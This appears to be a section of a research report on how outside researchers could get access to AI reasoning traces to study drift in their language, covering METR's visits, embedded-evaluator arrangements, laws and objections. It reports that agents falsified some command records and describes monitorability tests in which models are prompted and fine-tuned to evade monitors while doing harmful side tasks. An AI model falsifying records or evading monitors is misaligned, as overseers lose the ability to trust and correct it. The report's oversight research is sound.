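METR found excerpts from the traces difficult to interpret without extensive surrounding context. For example, the investigators thought "PHASEONE" was a stage of a project until they learned on their third visit that it was an agent's name. They had misread it because they didn't know what the name referred to, not because the agents had given an English word a strange meaning. A grader that saw one trace in isolation might well give it a low legibility score for the same reason.

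The agents also developed shared terms while exchanging messages. They called an agent "poisoned" if it had seen its task's answer in a way they believed would disqualify it. A frequency ratio would probably flag "poisoned" in these traces. But its special meaning seems to have spread between agents over a few days, so the word is no better evidence of drift than the "disguised vocabulary" of the Mythos 5 agents.

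Agents often seemed to understand messages that appeared to METR to have too little context. METR suggests that the agents shared implicit context because they were copies of the same or similar models working on similar tasks. If the same is true of traces, one copy of a model might easily follow another's reasoning when a person could not, and would then be a poor judge of whether people could understand it.

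People could not read so much text in six days, so METR's investigators had to rely heavily on an AI judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, to analyse it, using about $400,000 of free credit from OpenAI. About a tenth of the transcripts in the larger of the two sets they received came from GPT-5.6 Sol itself. METR reports that these AI analysts made several errors. One described differences between two sets of transcripts that did not exist, an especially worrying mistake for research on drift, which depends on comparing sets of text. A program that counts words could analyse much less, but it would not make that mistake.

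### How the access compares with the five requirements

METR met the requirement for verbatim text and had reasonable grounds to believe it had done so. It obtained the traces directly from the developers. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI attested that the transcripts were unredacted, and METR saw no sign of redaction. The agents had falsified some records of their commands in about 7% of the transcripts, but the cases METR found were small and obvious.

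METR's access falls short mainly for comparing successive models on the same prompts. METR already gives successive models largely the same software tasks to track how long a task they can complete, and many of these tasks take skilled people hours. With little extra work, raw traces from those runs could be compared across models on hard problems. But METR's sample from GPT-5.1-Codex-Max included only 31 transcripts from those tasks, 11 of them from the early checkpoint. METR did not specify how many GPT-5.6 Sol runs had visible reasoning.

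Nobody outside OpenAI can use the Hugging Face transcripts to fill the gap. Around 95% of the agents were copies of an internal research model that METR could not query, and OpenAI has since deactivated and encrypted it. A researcher could compare its traces with those from GPT-5.6 Sol, since both models worked on the same cyber tasks. However, OpenAI had selected transcripts of agents that used a shared message board. Many of those agents also had impossible tasks, so keeping only traces that end in a correct answer, as Emmons and colleagues do, would remove much of the sample.

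METR had too few traces in some cases and more than people could read in others. The 1,300 long transcripts would be enough to estimate how often a model uses a particular word, and publishing that rate per million tokens would not use up any of the 30 excerpts. OpenAI might not agree to this, since it also had METR remove some figures to protect its intellectual property.

Other researchers cannot check METR's reading of the traces because of the restrictions on publication, and the short visits limited what METR could check itself. METR ran some experiments on a smaller set of transcripts during the first two visits and could not repeat them all on the full set during the third. While writing its report, METR reconstructed one agent's message from two fragments, but warned that it was not fully confident in the result because the team had already left OpenAI's premises.

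## Proposals for lasting researcher access

METR's known periods of access lasted at most four weeks, while a study of drift has to follow a model through several releases. Researchers have proposed longer-lasting access, and in autumn 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI began to let outside evaluators work inside the companies. Few of these plans mention the language of the traces. Whether the plans could support a study of drift depends on who would see which text, for how long, and what those people could publish.

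### Raw traces for qualified outsiders

Davies and Bearman make the most direct proposal. They want developers to give embedded evaluators, independent verification organisations, governments and accredited researchers raw, unsummarized traces through an API. These qualified third parties would also get enough architectural detail to judge whether the model can do complex reasoning without writing anything down. Of the 21 possible disclosures Davies and Bearman scored, third-party access to traces ranked highest, with 22 points out of 25. It lost points only for how easily developers could provide it and how likely they were to agree, because of concerns about intellectual property and misuse.

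An API would suit a study of drift well. Researchers could choose their own hard prompts, send them to every new version, and collect as many traces as they could afford. But Davies and Bearman ask only for "clear terms specifying the conditions of access." They do not propose who would accredit researchers, how long a developer should keep an old version running, or how much of a trace a researcher could quote. Keeping old versions running matters because a researcher who notices an odd word in a new model will want to write prompts that bring it out, and can learn whether the word is new only by sending those prompts to the old model too.

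Davies and Bearman report that Google DeepMind, in its safety report on Gemini 4 Argon, says it may grant outsiders access to "raw chain-of-thought traces to bound latent capabilities" if this is proportionate to a specific assurance objective. Bounding a latent capability presumably means working out the most that a model could do. An evaluator testing for hidden skill at cyber attacks would therefore have a better case than someone studying vocabulary, and Google would decide either way. Still, Google has publicly acknowledged that outsiders can have good reasons to read raw traces, which it stopped showing to developers in May 2025.

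An older proposal would give more people access. *Making AI's Thinking More Transparent* (2025), a blog post from the Social Science Research Council, suggests "graduated transparency", with different access for different groups. Businesses that use models for critical work would see full traces. Safety researchers would get enough data to test methods of interpreting models, and regulators would get decision processes they could audit. The post doesn't specify how much data is enough for researchers or whether they could publish any of it.

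Voluntary openness can end quickly. In June 2025, the same post called Anthropic's policy the most transparent because the company showed its models' full reasoning, but Anthropic had begun to introduce summaries three weeks earlier.

### Outside review of the developers' own tests

Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026), by Greenblatt, Westover and Finnveden, responds to new architectures that might let models do much of their reasoning internally, or let agents exchange internal data instead of text. The three want developers to test how easily their models can hide reasoning from a monitor, and to show outside experts the unredacted results. The experts would check that the developer had described the results accurately, run their own experiments, and publish their findings, redacted to protect intellectual property. They would do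 this regularly, perhaps every six months.

The reviews would cover general-purpose internal models at least as capable as the best public models of six months earlier, including research prototypes that the company never releases. Access to these unreleased models would be very useful for studying drift. If a developer tried four training methods and released only one of the resulting models, reviewers could compare the language of all four and start to work out which method changed it. So far, outsiders have made such comparisons only with small open models.

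The tests measure concealment. In a typical one, a model tries to complete a harmful side task while a monitor reads its trace. The testers start with a simple prompt telling the model to avoid getting caught, then improve the prompt, then fine-tune the model to evade the monitor. A model whose traces were full of "marinade" would look perfectly monitorable on this test if the monitor kept catching it. Adding a legibility score would take little extra work because the traces would already exist. Redwood Research also suggests checking how obvious real misbehaviour is to a weaker, trusted model that reads the trace. If the same weak monitor did worse on each new model, drift would be one possible reason.

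Outsiders don't know whether a developer trained its traces to look readable, and another part of the plan could help with this. Redwood Research wants outside evaluators to confirm each model's "opaque serial depth", the length of the longest computation it can do without readable intermediate steps. The evaluators might not need to see the architecture. They could interview employees, who would also have a way to report false claims to them. Nobody has proposed the same procedure for claims about training on traces, but it should work there too, at least against deliberate lies. It would be less effective at catching accidental training on traces that employees had not noticed.

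Rohin Shah and Anca Dragan put more of the burden on developers in "The case for reasoning transparency", an essay that Google DeepMind's institute published in September 2026. According to Davies and Bearman, Shah and Dragan want developers to preserve transparent architectures, through their own commitments or under regulation. Developers would have to accept more scrutiny of training practices that might make traces opaque, and show that any move away from written reasoning had not made a model harder to monitor. This could force a company to measure its traces, but would not by itself let outside researchers read them.

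### Evaluators inside the companies

On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, committed the company to embedded evaluators. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged to do the same. The two companies have since offered quite different terms.

Anthropic described its approach in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026). Six METR employees now have office space, company hardware and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or, normally, model architecture. Raw traces are not among these exclusions, and Anthropic's risk assessment teams presumably read them.

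Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings about risks, incidents or company practices. It can require redactions in narrow categories, and METR can question them publicly as long as it does not reveal what was removed. This improves on METR's spring pilot with four companies, in which readers could not count on learning that a company had removed something. A statement that Claude's reasoning had become harder to read would probably count as a finding about risk. It is less clear whether METR could publish a table of word frequencies, because Anthropic might regard it as information about training.

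Few other researchers will get these terms soon. Anthropic is developing three tiers of access, and METR is in the highest. In the lowest, evaluators conduct a narrow investigation and need approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, started there. In the middle tier, evaluators receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions they can challenge. A university linguist would presumably enter at the lowest tier, and the embedded METR team could not simply pass the traces to them. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that even METR colleagues who work with Anthropic on other projects have no access to the team's work.

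OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November. The most promising for the study of drift is its plan with METR. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the plan at length. METR will assess OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, and will be able to sample checkpoints, transcripts from training and testing, and monitoring records. Successive checkpoints from one run revealed the change in o3's vocabulary. METR will be looking for misbehaviour that OpenAI's own monitors missed, but it can set its own priorities within the agreed access, so it could probably study changes in vocabulary too.

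Apollo Research, which co-wrote the study of o3, will have six people at OpenAI for four months. In *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo lists four questions about whether models try to subvert the controls on them. One is whether the relevant reasoning would be detectable, which depends partly on whether anyone can read it. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how redactions affect its conclusions.

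The other two agreements have less to do with language. Transluce will spend six weeks on site reviewing OpenAI's alignment evaluations, as it explains in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Goodfire will study the internal workings of models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers.

Critics say that this is much less than Altman promised. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation has sued OpenAI, objects in *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) that OpenAI can in many cases approve team members and choose which staff they may speak to. METR had asked in October for roughly the access to code and infrastructure that an employee studying similar questions would have. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that its plan was less expansive. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, complained that no assessor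 can read the company's internal Slack messages, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to staff the company has not approved in advance.

These limits would hardly affect a count of words, but they would make it much harder to explain a change in the count. If someone had fine-tuned the model on tidier traces, for example, an evaluator would probably learn of it from staff conversations. Mowshowitz seems right to welcome the pilot, which OpenAI could have refused to run, while saying that it does not fulfil the pledge of employee-level access.

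### What the law requires

No legal instrument considered here gives independent researchers a general right to read raw traces. Many rules on advanced AI apply once a developer has used a certain amount of computing power in training. Ansari compares the thresholds in the EU's AI Act, a since-revoked US executive order, and the emerging British rules, and finds that none of them covers what happens when a model is in use.

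The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, from July 2025, comes closest to a duty of access. Developers sign it voluntarily to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories of its safety and security chapter commit to giving independent evaluators free access to their most capable models on the market, including the chains of thought where these are available. This access is for monitoring systemic risks, and there are exceptions for models similar to ones already judged safe. Developers select the evaluators using criteria they publish. A researcher who could show that drift weakens the monitoring of a dangerous model might qualify. The access would be of little use for studying drift if a developer treated a summary as the chain of thought.

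California's SB 813, as introduced in 2025, would have let state-approved private bodies certify developers that applied. Certified developers would have gained some protection in lawsuits. A certifier could perhaps have insisted on seeing reasoning traces, but the bill did not give researchers a right to them.

In the September 2026 White House Accord on Super Intelligence, several leading developers pledged to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI presents its assessments as support for this commitment. The accord is voluntary, so outsiders' access in the United States still depends mostly on contracts developers choose to sign.

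### Objections to access

Developers worry most openly about distillation, the training of rival models on their traces. Davies and Bearman accept this concern, which is one reason they would admit only qualified third parties. This restriction answers most of the concern, because a few dozen researchers with contracts and a cap on their requests are very different from the thousands of fake accounts that Anthropic complains about. It works less well for graduated access, because if every business with a critical application could read full traces, a rival could set up such a business.

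A trace may also contain dangerous information that the model leaves out of its answer, such as a step in making a weapon. Evaluators who test for such abilities have to see this material and need secure ways to handle it. Researchers studying drift can mostly avoid it by using mathematics or programming problems, and someone can check excerpts before publication. However, they would miss any odd language that appears only when a model reasons about dangerous subjects.

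Ansari notes that monitoring individual requests affects users' privacy in a way that monitoring a training run does not. A trace can repeat whatever a customer typed, including medical or legal details. This is a good reason not to give researchers customers' conversations, and Anthropic withholds customer data even from METR. It does not apply to prompts that the researchers write themselves, but those prompts may not be typical of real work. Anthropic saw the worst language in Claude Mythos 5 during long attempts in a few training environments, and if long sessions with customers cause similar trouble, a set of exam questions would not reveal it. A developer could run the same counts on customers' traces and publish only the totals.

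The concern about trade secrets is harder to answer. According to Reuters, Anthropic and OpenAI sought significant control over what reviewers could publish, although Anthropic became more open as the talks went on. The same fact can be both a commercial secret and evidence of risk, which leads to disputes over redactions. Even word counts can reveal details of how a model was trained. When "marinade" appeared in both o3's and GPT-5's traces, outsiders suspected that OpenAI had trained one model on the other's reasoning.

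Developers sometimes publish sensitive measurements when they think the reason is good enough. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, released the company's internal figures on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Pachocki conceded that the figures give competitors a clearer picture of where OpenAI stands, but judged shared safety measures more urgent. The figures concern an early stage of training and contain nothing about the language of traces. But the rate at which "marinade" appears in traces would probably be worth much less to a competitor than a measure of how fast OpenAI's models are improving.

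Evaluators depend on developers for access, which may give the public less reason to trust their results. Developers choose their reviewers and can decline to invite them back. Anthropic says that evaluators should hold no equity in the company and should not depend on it financially or operationally. Apollo and METR have both kept the right to describe limits on their work. These rules help against obvious conflicts of interest and undisclosed redactions, but they don't help much if an evaluator softens a report to keep its access, which readers could not detect. Letting a government or an independent body choose the evaluators would reduce this pressure, as would publishing results in a form that a rival research group could check.

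Developers also argue that if traces were published, readers would pressure them to train traces to look good. In an issue brief from January 2026, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, declines to recommend public disclosure of traces for this reason. But it recommends that developers publish scores for how clear and coherent their models' reasoning is. The objection therefore applies to publishing the traces and still allows developers to publish measurements of them.

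### An illustration with 500 prompts

The following arrangement and its figures are hypothetical. An outside group writes 500 hard problems in mathematics and programming. A developer runs them on four successive versions of a model, A to D, with the same settings. If the average trace is 8,000 words long, each version produces 4 million words. A program on the developer's computers counts the words, and the same grader model scores every trace for legibility from 0 to 4.

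The outside group receives only the totals and a small sample of text. Version D uses "anchor" 400 times per million words, compared with 20 times per million in human solutions to similar problems, so its frequency ratio is 400 ÷ 20 = 20.

| Version | "Anchor" per million words | Frequency ratio | Traces containing "anchor", out of 500 | Average legibility | Traces scoring 0 or 1, out of 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
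| A | 20 | 1 | 60 | 3.95 | 1 |
| B | 25 | 1.25 | 72 | 3.94 | 2 |
| C | 120 | 6 | 210 | 3.90 | 3 |
| D | 400 | 20 | 340 | 3.78 | 12 |

The legibility columns cover only the 300 problems that all four versions solved, so that harder problems don't distort the comparison. The average falls by only 0.17 points, but the number of nearly unreadable traces rises from 1 to 12. Version D's 1,600 uses of "anchor" are spread across 340 traces, which suggests a habit rather than an occasional breakdown in which a few traces get stuck in a loop.

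A sample of 300 traces is large enough to detect fairly rare problems. If 1% of a version's traces were illegible, the chance of finding none in the sample would be about 5%, compared with 44% for METR's 81 transcripts from GPT-5.1-Codex-Max.

For the published sample, the program randomly picks 25 passages of 200 words from each version, each from a different trace. The developer removes anything dangerous or secret and reports how many passages it removed. If 4% of version D's traces are nearly unreadable, as in the table, there is a 36% chance that none of the 25 passages comes from one. It would therefore be sensible to also publish a few of the worst-scoring passages, clearly labelled, so that readers can judge whether the grader was right about them.

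This would meet the objection about distillation, because the random sample contains only fragments, totaling 20,000 of 16 million words, or one in 800. The choice of prompts and the check before publication deal with most of the dangerous content, and the study uses no customer data. Trade secrets are still a partial problem, since the trend in "anchor" might give competitors a hint about training. The arrangement also does little to reduce dependence on the developer, which runs everything and could stop after version C if the figures looked bad.

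Outsiders would also have to trust the developer, which could feed the program tidied traces, leave some out, or test a version that differs from the one it sells. It could also train later versions on the prompts, even by accident, because it would have seen them when it ran version A. The counts would miss a familiar word that changed its meaning without becoming more common, and they would not show whether the developer had trained the model to write readable traces.

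An embedded evaluator could check the first group of problems by rerunning 20 of the prompts and comparing the new traces with the stored ones. The traces would not match exactly, because models choose words partly at random, but the odd vocabulary and typical scores should be similar.

A secure enclave, a protected part of a computing system, may also offer a technical solution. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes how the auditing organisation AVERI tested Gemini inside an enclave on Google's system. Both sides approved the code before AVERI's encrypted prompts and Google's model weights entered, and neither side saw what the other had supplied. An enclave could run the counting program in the same way and release only the totals, which would keep the prompts out of later training and prove which program had run. Google's staff could not check excerpts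 without seeing text that might reveal the prompts, so the published sample would have to come from prompts that the group was willing to retire. The design does not guarantee publication either, since AVERI gave its results to Google in a confidential report and published no safety score.

The table compares the arrangements against the five requirements for a study of drift. It omits Shah and Dragan's proposals because they concern what developers should demonstrate, not who may read traces.

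| Arrangement | Verbatim text | Certainty that it is verbatim | Same prompts on successive versions | Enough traces from hard tasks | Permission to publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| API access (Davies and Bearman) | Yes | Depends on the developer's word | Yes, while old versions stay available | Yes, within any cap on requests | Left to the terms |
| Google DeepMind's conditional offer | Yes, for a specific purpose | Depends on Google's word | Not promised | Not promised | Not promised |
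| Graduated access (*Making AI's Thinking More Transparent*) | Yes for some businesses, unclear for researchers | Not addressed | Possible for those businesses | Possible for those businesses | Not addressed |
| Reviews of developers' tests (Redwood Research) | Probably | Good, since reviewers run their own tests | Possible, about every six months | Probably | Yes, with redactions |
| METR at Anthropic | Probably | Good | Possible if the access lasts | Probably | Yes for findings on risk, with narrow redactions |
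| METR and Apollo at OpenAI | Probably, for selected models and runs | Good | Possible across checkpoints, uncertain across releases | Probably | Reports planned, with redactions for Apollo and METR's terms less clear |
| 500-prompt illustration | Only in a small sample | Weak without an outside check | Yes | Yes | Totals and a vetted sample |
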